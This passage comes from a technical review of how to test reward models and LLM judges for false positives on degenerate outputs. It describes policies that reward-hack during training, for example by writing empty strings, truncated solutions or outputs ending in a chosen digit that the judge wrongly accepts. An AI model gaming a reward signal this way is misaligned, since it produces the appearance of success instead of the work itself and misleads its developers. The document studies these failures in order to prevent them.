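The completely empty string was therefore probably new to the judge, though the training data probably included other strings from the same family. The result is still useful because developers also want protection against close variants, but it doesn't show that protection carried over from chat-template text to a different family. The wrong answers in the data may also have helped, as they may have for Multi-sub RM.

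The fall from 11,594 to 74 also overstates how much the judge changed. Both numbers count accepted empty strings, and a policy that gets no reward for empty strings will usually write fewer of them. To measure the judge's improvement, the tester would have to divide each number by how many empty strings the policy wrote.

### A judge that passed on fixed strings and failed in training

The best evidence that optimisation exposes failures that fixed strings miss comes from another judge, general-verifier, which writes some reasoning before its verdict. Its failure rate on fixed strings was below 4% on all four test sets. But when Li and colleagues used it to reward the same small policy, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 outputs in each run were false positives.

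The policy had learned to write solutions that broke off or never reached an answer. General-verifier then supplied the missing answer in its own reasoning and approved the solution. The fixed strings were at most seven tokens long, so they included no unfinished solutions like these. Such solutions are less obviously degenerate than a colon, since they may contain some sensible mathematics, but a policy that learns to leave out the answer is of little use.

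Omni-Judge had accepted at least one fixed string on nearly every MATH problem, yet the same policy did not collapse when Omni-Judge provided the reward. The fixed strings that Omni-Judge wrongly accepts are mostly pieces of chat-template text, which this policy never wrote. The policy did write empty and plainly wrong answers, but Omni-Judge rejected them. A developer who had chosen between these two judges by their results on fixed strings would have picked the one that failed in training.

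However, the fixed strings were still relevant to what policies do. In the runs with the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, the policy wrote some chat-template text on its own, including more than 200 outputs on GSM8K that resembled "You are a helpful assistant". A search can therefore find some failures in advance, but a low failure rate on its strings doesn't guarantee a run without failures.

### Policy training against hardened scalar models

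For scalar reward models, a useful comparison comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They hardened reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several kinds of altered text at once. The alterations included misspelled or repeated words, tokens swapped to raise the score, and unrelated sentences inserted into a response. During training, they added a penalty whenever the altered text y′ scored higher than the original y:

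$$\text{penalty} = w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

The weight w sets how strongly the penalty counts. The penalty is 0.25w if the altered response scores 0.5 points higher, and zero if it scores lower. The full recipe also included training on small changes to each token's numerical representation.

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against ordinary and hardened reward models, using two strengths of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts and judged each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The remaining comparisons were ties.

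| Hardening strength | Penalty against drift | Preferred the hardened model's policy | Preferred the ordinary model's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

The differences are small but statistically significant. The significance test covers variation between prompts, though, and repeated training runs might vary as well.

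The policies trained on hardened models also moved less far from their starting point, but this probably doesn't explain their whole advantage. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, too much movement eventually lowered quality. In this case, however, holding the policy trained with the ordinary reward model closer to its start made it worse. It beat the untrained policy in 55.5% of comparisons under the weaker penalty but only 52.5% under the stronger one.

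The same numbers also limit what we can conclude from the experiment about collapse. If a weaker penalty still gave better results, the policies had probably not reached the point where further optimisation does harm. The experiment suggests that hardened models are somewhat better to train against, but it doesn't show that hardening prevented a collapse.

The most strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss on ordinary comparisons than the unhardened one, but it produced policies that the judge preferred. This supports the case for testing with a policy, since a developer who relied on that loss would have chosen the worse reward model.

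### What a training run can miss

A weak policy may be unable to find a flaw that a stronger one would find. In the Omni-Judge experiment, for example, the policy did not collapse even with the original judge, so runs like these could not show whether hardening that judge helps. But a stronger policy is not always a harder test. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the original Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, three runs gave 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none reached the threshold for a collapse. A stronger policy solves more problems correctly and gains less from an accepted empty string. The safest choice is therefore to test with the policy that the developer intends to train.

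A collapse does not always point to a flaw in the reward model either. In one MATH run with the original judge, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then its outputs shortened rapidly and were empty by step 170. If they stayed empty until the end, the policy wrote more than 5,000 empty strings, and the judge accepted about 200 of them, less than 4%. Coherent answers would have been accepted more often, since 15.4% of all outputs in these runs were correct. Unstable training may have caused part of this collapse, but it is unlikely to fully explain the collapses, because the same policy did not collapse with Omni-Judge. A few runs with an exact answer-checking program as the reward would show how often the policy collapses without a flaw in the reward.

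Optimising a policy against the reward model also takes more compute than searching for strings. Li and colleagues used four H100 GPUs for about three hours per condition. If that covers a single run, ten runs take about 120 GPU-hours. Their string search took at most 40 minutes on one GPU for each model and dataset. Ten runs are feasible for a small policy, and one run would take less compute than hardening the 30-billion-parameter judge, which took 8.3 hours on four H100s. With a large policy and long answers, ten full runs may take too much compute, and a developer would have to rely on fewer runs or a smaller policy.

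Finally, a tester cannot tell from a clean run alone why the reward model passed. The toy judge that stored five strings would pass if the policy tried only those five, and the one with the length rule would pass if the policy never tried a long loop. The saved outputs can narrow this down a little if the tester also checks the ones the judge rejected. For example, if the policy wrote thousands of empty strings and the judge rejected nearly all of them, but the policy never wrote a loop, the run tested empty strings thoroughly and did not test loops.

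## How different a held-out output must be

A policy tests a reward model only on the outputs the policy writes. To learn how the reward model scores other outputs, a developer has to collect some and keep them out of the hardening data. The result then depends on how closely the held-out outputs resemble the training ones. People may disagree about whether a string counts as unseen if it does not occur in the training data but may only reword one that does.

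### A ladder of novelty

Suppose a developer hardens a reward model only on opening phrases, given as responses to arithmetic questions, and one of the phrases is "Let's solve this problem step by step." Each test below differs more from that string than the one before.

| Test | Example | A pass rules out that the model | A pass still allows that the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The same phrase, after "Why do leaves change colour?" | stored the phrase only together with its prompts | stored the phrase itself |
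| Small variant | The phrase in capitals, with extra spaces or in Spanish | stored only the exact characters | stored the phrase in a looser form |
| New string, same template | "Let's work through this question carefully." | rejects only stored phrases and close variants | learned what opening phrases look like |
| New family | "The answer is", fifty times over | learned only what opening phrases look like | learned a shortcut that covers both families |
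| Different collapsed policy | Whatever a policy wrote when it collapsed in a separate run | passed only because the tester chose easy examples | fails on outputs that this policy never wrote |

With new prompts and small variants, a failure is more informative than a pass. Almost any kind of learning would lead a model to reject the same phrase after a different question, so a model that accepts it there has learned very little. With a new family of degenerate outputs, a pass is more informative, because memorisation can hardly explain it. Failing on loops, for example, doesn't show that a model memorised strings, since it may have a sound rule for opening phrases that doesn't cover loops.

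The ladder also helps sort earlier results. Zhao and colleagues used thousands of questions, but these tested only new prompts. Master-RM's low error rate on opening phrases is a same-template result. Its low error rate on punctuation marks is stronger evidence because it is a new-family result.

Outputs from another collapsed policy are realistic, but they may have little variety. In Li and colleagues' training runs with the original judge, 88% of the false positives were empty strings. A tester who collected them all would have thousands of outputs, mostly from a single family.

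A reward model could pass every test in the table by using a broad shortcut. In arithmetic, the rule "reject anything without a digit" works on opening phrases, loops of words and empty strings. Detecting such a rule requires matched pairs of good and bad outputs.

### Inoculation tests

The logic behind these tests comes from research on language understanding. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) studied challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to make a model fail. Most of the sets tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, because models tended to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction.

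"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" took a model trained on ordinary data, trained it further on a few challenge examples, and then tested it on new examples of both kinds. If the model did well on both, its original training data had probably lacked examples like the challenge ones. If it still did badly on the challenge examples, the model probably could not handle them. If its performance on ordinary data fell, that suggests the two datasets conflict in some way.

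All three outcomes occurred. After training on 100 more examples, a model called ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on the "false is not true" set and kept its ordinary accuracy. Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words. On the numerical reasoning set, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ordinary accuracy fell substantially.

Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, so they examined the numerical set. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on it. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. The model could therefore do well on new examples from this set without learning to reason about numbers.

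Hardening a reward model follows much the same procedure, but the degenerate outputs in a hardening set all share one label. Liu and colleagues warn that their test reveals little when most challenge examples have the same label, since the model can simply learn to output that label. Even if the developer adds good answers, the model can still learn a shortcut that separates them from the degenerate outputs.

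Later the same year, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, controlled how the training and test examples differed. They used sentence templates to generate about 600,000 examples of numerical reasoning, such as whether a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years. They first kept some templates only for testing. The language model BERT seemed to have learned the task after about 10,000 training examples, which by the reasoning of Liu and colleagues meant that the fault had been in the original data.

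Rozen and colleagues then kept the templates the same and changed the numbers. They trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, although it did much better on new examples within the training range. They suggest that it had mostly memorised which number was larger in each pair. The test with new templates had not revealed this because its numbers came from the same range as the training numbers.

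A second experiment used pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". This time BERT handled new verbs well, but training on simple sentences did not fully prepare it for complex ones. In the earlier experiment with numbers, sentence complexity had made little difference. It is therefore hard to predict which kind of novelty will cause failures, so a hardened reward model should be tested on strings that differ from its training data in length, language and character type as well as wording.

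Inoculation can also harm performance on ordinary data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to questions about tables, with 100 to 300 altered examples, and reports that accuracy improved on the harder altered questions but fell on the original ones. This is a reason to test a reward model on good answers alongside every held-out family.

### Leaving out one family at a time

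Leave-one-family-out testing applies the same idea to whole families of degenerate output:

1. Before any training, define each family with a written rule or a program that generates it, and collect strings for each.
2. Remove near-duplicates, both within families and between them.
3. For each family in turn, harden a fresh copy of the reward model on all the other families, with the same settings and the same total number of examples.
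4. Test every copy on every family and on good answers, and enter the results in a grid.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare n-grams, which are sequences of n words or characters. The overlap between two strings is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. For very short strings, the choice between words and characters matters a lot. "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Let's solve the problem step by step." share only 2 of 8 three-word sequences, an overlap of 0.25, so a filter set at 0.5 would keep both. With three-character sequences, ignoring capitals, they share 29 of 36, an overlap of 0.81, so the same filter would flag them as near-duplicates.

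Neither version would reliably catch a translation. For that, the tester can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings may work poorly on a lone colon or random tokens, which have little meaning to compare. Using both methods is safer, and the tester can choose the thresholds by checking some pairs by hand.

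To read the grid, the tester also needs one reward model without hardening and one hardened on every family. The numbers below are invented for a judge and four families. They are false positive rates in percent, except in the last column, which gives the true positive rate.

| Families in the hardening data | Empty | Opening phrases | Loops | Chat-template text | Good answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
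| None | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 97 |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| All but empty | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| All but opening phrases | 0 | **5** | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| All but loops | 0 | 1 | **28** | 1 | 96 |
| All but chat-template text | 0 | 1 | 1 | **20** | 96 |

The bold numbers are the held-out results. For each family f, the share of the improvement that carries over from the other families is

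$$\text{carry-over}(f) = \frac{F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{without } f}}{F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{all}}}$$

where each F is the false positive rate on family f. The carry-over is 97% for empty strings, 90% for opening phrases, 61% for chat-template text and 7% for loops. A developer who looked only at the second row would think that all four families were equally safe. The 93% missing for loops is not all memorisation of particular strings, though. Part of it may be a sound rule about loops that the model could learn only from loops.

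The grid describes a hardening recipe more than any single model, because the developer would deploy the model hardened on all four families, which has no new family left to be tested on. The grid also takes a lot of compute. Nine families with three random seeds each require 27 hardened models, or about 900 GPU-hours at the 33 GPU-hours that Li and colleagues needed to harden their 30-billion-parameter judge.

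Nobody seems to have published a complete grid of this kind for degenerate outputs. The closest work is on scalar reward models. Tamber and colleagues trained separate models, each on one kind of altered text, and tested each model against four kinds of attack. Protection carried over unevenly. Training on one kind at a time, instead of leaving one out, makes this a harder test than a developer needs, since most developers would train against every kind they know.

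### Who draws the boundaries

The result of a leave-one-family-out test depends heavily on how the tester groups the strings. Suppose a tester treats blank spaces and line breaks as two families. The copy trained without blank spaces was still trained on line breaks, so it will probably pass. The tester will then report protection against a new family, even though blank spaces hardly differ from line breaks.

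Li and colleagues used a program that looks for surface markers to sort one pool of 265 strings into nine classes. The largest class has 130 strings of short ordinary text, such as a pair of hash signs. The next has 100 strings that contain the marker that opens a speaker's turn. Five of the classes have at most two strings each, so holding out one of those would leave only one or two strings to test on.

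To check the classes, they gave a Claude model and a Gemini model the names and one-line definitions and had each sort the strings as well. Every pair among the three classifiers agreed almost perfectly (0.93 or more, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the definitions are clear, but not that the classes are different enough for a held-out test, since two people could also agree perfectly on which strings contain a comma and which a semicolon. Seven of the nine classes seem to consist of special markers from the model's input format, which many testers would count as one family.

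Automatic grouping doesn't easily settle which strings count as different. Li and colleagues tried two methods, clustering strings by their embeddings and by which prompts they fooled the judge on. They used the groups to balance the hardening data rather than to define a test, and the hardened judges still failed on 96% to 99% of prompts with held-out strings. The second method would have another problem in a test. If a tester merges families whenever a model treats them alike, any two families between which protection carries over will be merged, so the test can never show that it carries over.

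Another way to divide strings is by source. In their main held-out test, Li and colleagues trained on strings from one series of language models and tested on strings from others. A similar change of source can happen in practice when a developer hardens a judge on one model's outputs and then uses it to train another model. But different models can produce the same kind of string, so strings from a new model may not belong to a new family.

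It is safest if someone outside the hardening work defines the families of outputs before training. The tester can then report results twice, once with narrow families and once with related families merged. If protection carries over between narrow families but not between merged ones, the reward model has probably learned something about the merged group and little beyond it.

### Why families are the unit to count

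Suppose a hardened judge rejects all 300 strings in a held-out test. If the strings are independent draws and the judge's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For n draws without a failure, it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 300 strings, the bound is 1.0%. The same formula applies to families if we count how many the judge passed, where passing a family could mean accepting fewer than 1% of its strings.

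| Passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the 300 strings come from nine families and the judge passes all nine, it could still fail on more than a quarter of new families. If it fails one of the nine, the upper bound on its failure rate for new families rises to 43%. If the nine are really three groups, as may be true of Li and colleagues' classes, the bound is 63% even when the judge passes all of them.

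Strings from the same family tend to pass or fail together, which is why the extra strings add so little. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

Here m is the number of strings per family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For 300 strings in nine equal families, a ρ of 0.5 gives an effective sample of about 17 and a bound of roughly 16%. With a ρ of 1, the effective sample is nine. A test without failures gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from the unhardened model or assume it is 1.

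The 28% also relies on the nine families being independent draws from all existing families, and they never quite are. Researchers test the families they have thought of, and they may have missed others because those are unusual. In a leave-one-family-out test, the nine results also come from nine models that share most of their training data. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

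This bound does not estimate how often a training run will go wrong, since a policy may write outputs from only one or two families. The number of families is the relevant sample size for a claim that hardening protects against new kinds of degenerate output. More strings per family help measure the failure rate within that family.

A developer can shorten the list of families by handling some of them with fixed rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions about images, using a judge for the criteria that a program could not check. Separate rules set the reward to zero, whatever the judge's verdict, for responses with repetition loops, mixed languages or excessive length. The judge then doesn't need to generalise to loops that the rule catches. But the rule also rejects the correct response when a user asks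 for repetition.

### Testing every one-token response

For very short outputs, the tester can score every possible string instead of a sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten scalar reward models every token in their vocabulary as a complete response. That meant about 128,000 responses for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. The vocabularies include blank space of different kinds, fragments of code and control tokens, so the method covers the one-token members of several families of degenerate output. For a given prompt, the tester can report the exact share of degenerate tokens that score above a good answer.

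Christian and colleagues studied the values in these models, not hardening. One of their prompts was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A 3-billion-parameter model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse" at about −11.4. A smaller model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence. Even reward models from the same developer can therefore differ a good deal in which bad outputs they penalise most.

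Some tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well whether the prompt asked for the best thing ever or the worst. Most of the models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Both patterns matter for degenerate outputs because a policy that gives the same response to every prompt would score higher with a common, noncommittal word.

The results also show why small variants are a weak test. The 3-billion-parameter model gave "Love" the same score with and without a space in front. The model may treat the two alike, or the software may have removed the space before scoring. Either way, adding the space did not test the model on anything new.

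As a test of hardening, the method is limited by its prompts and by the length of the responses it can search. Christian and colleagues used three prompts that all asked for a single word, so a one-token response had the right form. To test for degenerate outputs, a developer would have to repeat the search with prompts that need a full answer, and would still cover only a sample of prompts. Searching every string also becomes impractical beyond one token. At a thousand scores per second, scoring all 128,000 single tokens takes about two minutes, all pairs about six months, and all triples about 66,000 years. For longer strings, Christian and colleagues switched to a search guided by the model's gradients, which can find high-scoring strings but cannot show that none remain.

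### When a test set becomes training data

A held-out family is no longer held out once someone trains on it. Zhao and colleagues published their ten strings as a test, and Li and colleagues later hardened Omni-Judge on them to compare them with their own training material. The comparison was fair because they tested the result on other strings, but a low error rate on the original ten would now be almost meaningless for that judge. Any developer can train on the published strings, perhaps unknowingly if a public dataset includes them.

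A test set can also leak when developers use it to choose between recipes. Suppose a developer tries 20 recipes, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 30 strings. Each recipe has a 4% chance of passing on every string, but if the results are independent, there is about a 58% chance that at least one will. The developer would then pick that recipe and report a perfect score. Li and colleagues compared four sizes of a balanced training sample on the same held-out strings, so the result for the best size is probably slightly better than it would be on new strings.

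One remedy is for an outside team to keep the test strings private, run the reward model itself and report only the rates, ideally for a limited number of attempts. But then nobody else can check the strings for mistakes like those in Li and colleagues' pool, where some strings contained a correct answer.

The other remedy is to refresh the set. Li and colleagues ran a second search and found 3,954 new strings, on which their best-balanced version of Omni-Judge failed at roughly the same rate as before. But repeating the same search mostly guards against memorising particular strings, since it may return to the same families. To find new families, the tester needs a different source, such as another search method, a newly collapsed policy or a person who has not seen the existing list.

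### What current benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks for reward models seem to contain few, if any, degenerate outputs. RewardBench gives the model a prompt with a better and a worse response, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes the differences as often subtle. RewardBench 2 has one correct and three incorrect responses per prompt. The incorrect responses quoted in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) include a short piece of Game of Thrones fan fiction and a recipe for burger sauce, both coherent.

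According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, with no category for degenerate outputs. Its creators made the worse chat responses by inserting factual errors into good ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise keeps the two responses close in wording, so that a reward model can't tell them apart by length or style.

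This suits these benchmarks, because an obviously broken response would make a comparison too easy for most models. But a high score therefore gives little information about how a model rates empty strings or loops. Li and colleagues tested LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model, on 100 RewardBench examples with rejected responses. LMUnit rated 37.7% of the ordinary rejected responses at least 4 out of 5. With strings they had found using a much smaller judge, that share averaged 80.9%.

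Existing benchmarks would be easy to extend because they already supply prompts with good answers. A tester could add one response from each family to every prompt and report how often each family's responses score higher than the good answers. With nine families and the 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench, a scalar reward model would have to score about 12,000 more responses.

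## Telling a learned fault from a shortcut

A reward model that rejects every held-out family may still be following a crude rule, such as "reject anything short, repetitive or unfamiliar". That rule covers nearly all the families described earlier. Empty strings, punctuation and opening phrases are short, loops are repetitive, and random tokens and leaked chat-template text are unfamiliar. It would miss only long copied prompts. Holding out one family at a time may not reveal the rule, because the model can learn it from the other families. For example, if empty strings are held out, training on opening phrases can still teach the model to reject short outputs.

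### Where shortcuts come from

Pang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a reward model may give high scores to bad outputs, and built a Sudoku experiment for each.

In noise-induced correlation, wrong labels follow a pattern. The researchers trained a classifier on a million Sudoku grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids of the same kind, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers then tried. When they used it as the reward, about 85% of the policy's grids soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, although fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training. The same wrong labels did far less damage to a generator that simply imitated the grids labelled valid,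 which got 74.7% right.

In a naturally occurring correlation, the labels are right but an irrelevant feature correlates with them. The classifier that only checked the last nine cells for repeats had learned one. Pang and colleagues also found the problem in Chinese-to-English translation, where their reward model was trained on errors marked by experts and scored each token. The experts marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, and the policy came to put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct" and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

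The remaining source is covariate shift, where the policy writes outputs unlike those in the training data. Here, every training grid ended in 1, so training did not determine how the classifier should rate grids ending in other digits. It accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits.

Hardening addresses covariate shift by adding the missing outputs, but it can introduce the other two problems. If the added examples are all short and all labelled bad, shortness predicts the label. Automatic labelling can also produce systematically wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, labelled the first sentence of each generated solution NO. On an easy question, that sentence may already contain the answer, and the example then trains the judge to reject a short correct response.

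### How few examples a shortcut needs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to shift a scalar reward model. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and removed the examples that contained the format under study (lists or bold text). Then they added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for that format, and labelled the formatted version as better. They tested each reward model on 200 such pairs. A model that ignores format should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

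| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The dataset had at most 71,600 comparisons, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. With 200 test pairs, the percentages have margins of error of about 4.5 to 7 points. Most differences between neighbouring rows are therefore uncertain, but the jumps from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists and from 66.0% to 88.0% for bold text are too large to be chance.

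In a comparison, learning that lists are better is the same as learning that answers without lists are worse, so a few hundred short strings labelled as worse might teach "short means bad" just as quickly. But the experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to learn, because the two responses differed only in format. In hardening data, the fault also separates good responses from bad ones, so the model can learn the fault, the shortcut or some of both. The experiment shows that a few examples can be enough to teach a shortcut, but we can't tell from it how often hardening does so.

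Weakening one shortcut can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data meant to reduce several biases. It preferred bold text less often than the original model (77.5% against 95.5%) but lists more often (84% against 68.5%). Other repairs have helped more broadly. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that scalar reward models and judges both rank responses much less accurately after changes such as paraphrasing, but that training a reward model to be robust to paraphrases also helped with other changes.

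Zhang and colleagues nearly removed a bias towards lists that they had identified in advance. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons. This method only works for features that someone has already thought to measure.

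### Paired controls

A paired control gives the reward model the same string with two different prompts. The string is a good answer to one and a degenerate answer to the other, so the score should change with the prompt.

| String | Good answer to | Degenerate answer to | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | What is 2 + 2? | Why do leaves change colour in autumn? | Short means bad |
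| Home by morning, home by morning, home by morning, home by morning | Write a refrain that repeats "home by morning" four times. | Summarise the plot of Hamlet. | Repetition means bad |
| `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{4}` | Write a regular expression that matches numbers like 555-0123. | Who wrote Middlemarch? | Symbols mean bad |
| Mae'n bwrw glaw. | Translate "It is raining" into Welsh. | How do vaccines work? | Unfamiliar means bad |

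A judge that uses only the string gives the same verdict for both items in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy would be 50%, which could look like partial success. It is better to count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are correct, because this judge would then pass none.

A judge that guessed at random would pass a quarter of the pairs, so the tester also needs controls where the verdict should stay the same. Some tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reverse the meaning of a response, which should flip the verdict, and others are controls that change only the layout or wording.

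With a scalar reward model, the floating level of scores is a problem here, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out for tests that move a response from one prompt to another. The level cancels if the tester scores two strings on both prompts. If string s is a good answer to prompt A, and string t to prompt B, the quantity to compute is

$$D = \big[r(A,s) - r(A,t)\big] - \big[r(B,s) - r(B,t)\big]$$

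If each score is the sum of a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends only on the string, D is zero. For example, let A be the prompt "What is 2 + 2?", B the prompt "Why do leaves change colour?", s the answer "4", and t a paragraph about chlorophyll. A good reward model might score s 2.5 points above t on A and 3.5 points below t on B, so D = 2.5 − (−3.5) = 6. A model that rewards only length might score s 2.5 points below t on both prompts, so D = 0.

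"4" should score above the paragraph on A and below it on B, and a positive D doesn't guarantee both. If "4" scored 0.5 points below the paragraph on A and 3.5 points below it on B, D would be 3, but the model would still prefer the paragraph as an answer to "What is 2 + 2?"

The choice of prompts can also create shortcuts. If every prompt that calls for a short answer is itself short, a model could pass by matching the answer's length to the prompt's. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take some of their substitute prompts from those within 10% of the original's length, and the same precaution would work here.

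Judges that see a reference answer need stricter test pairs, because if both the reference and the response are "4", the judge can pass by matching characters. Each short correct response that Li and colleagues gave Master-RM-7B contained the reference answer, which limits what we can learn from those responses. Accepting "102" and rejecting "Solution" rules out a simple length rule, but a judge could do both by checking whether the reference appears in the response. Such a judge would also accept "Case 1:" when the answer is 1. Writing the correct answer in another form, such as "four" for "4", would test whether the judge relies on matching characters.

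Work on mathematics problems gives some evidence on whether reward models use the prompt at all. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a one-billion-parameter Llama model write eight solutions to each problem and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four test sets.

| What the reward model was given | Correct answers |
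|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8% |
| The question and the solution | 35.2% |
| The solution only | 32.2% |
| The solution and a question from another problem | 24.0% |

Removing the question made the selection only slightly worse, while swapping it made the selection useless. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly checks whether its input is consistent. A full solution often repeats enough of the problem for the model to score it without the question. A lone "4" repeats none of the problem, so a paired control on a short string is a stricter test of whether the model uses the prompt. The reward model in this experiment had not been hardened, so the result doesn't show whether hardening makes a model rely more on the string and less on the prompt.

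### Graded damage

Another way to expose a crude rule is to damage a good answer a little at a time and watch how the score changes. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test automatic metrics for translations, summaries and open-ended text. The researchers damaged human-written text by fixed rules, such as cutting off the end or swapping sentences, and expected a good metric's score to fall steadily as the damage increased.

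The measure of damage was the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the damaged one, divided by the original's length. This put different kinds of damage on one scale. For example, cutting the last 5 tokens off a 20-token text gives 0.25.

The metrics passed most of the tests, but several popular metrics, including BERTScore, failed when the researchers cut off the end of the text. BERTScore compares a summary with a human-written reference. Its usual version combines precision (how much of the summary matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the summary covers). Cutting a summary short lowered recall but raised precision, so the combined score did not fall.

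Tianxing He and colleagues also appended copies of a text's last four tokens. BLEURT, a translation metric, gave the original translations an average score of 0.716. The score fell to 0.666 with 10 copies, but rose to 0.683 with 20 and 0.689 with 30. BLEURT would have passed a test that used only 10 copies. It is a text metric, not a reward model built for training a chat model, but the weakness can matter in training. When Pang and colleagues used a smaller version of BLEURT as the reward, long translations became more repetitive as the score rose.

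A tester could check a hardened reward model by repeating one sentence of a good answer 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times. The invented scores below are differences from the undamaged answer's score.

| Times the sentence appears | Steady fall | Sudden step | Fall and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| 8 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 16 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −0.4 |

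All three models penalise the loop of 16 to some extent, but only the first responds to repetition as a person would. A sudden drop in score at one exact length suggests a cut-off, perhaps at the length of the shortest loop in the hardening data. To find the cause, the tester can repeat a sentence twice as long. If the drop now comes after half as many repetitions, the model is reacting to total length, and if it comes after the same number, to the repetition count. Scoring ordinary text of the same length would show whether length alone triggers the penalty.

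Software limits can also produce a step. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut inputs off at 4,096 tokens, and a reward model can't react to repetition that has been removed from its input.

A judge that answers yes or no must switch at some point on each prompt, so the tester should plot the share of prompts on which it still answers YES. A switch at nearly the same length on every prompt again suggests a cut-off. A sudden change is sometimes correct, though. When the tester shortens a mathematics solution from the end, the verdict should change as soon as the answer disappears. Replacing a random 10%, 25%, 50% and then 75% of the words spreads the damage more evenly, so the average should fall more gradually.

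The tester also has to decide how to damage the answers. With a fixed rule, the tester knows exactly what changed in each answer. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) instead uses a language model to corrupt an answer to a requested level, which allows subtler damage, but the model may not do what the prompt asks. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a study in which a model failed to write the false answers it was asked for, and nobody noticed. The faulty data made one judge's accuracy appear to fall by 32 points between languages, and this spurious drop persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 examples.

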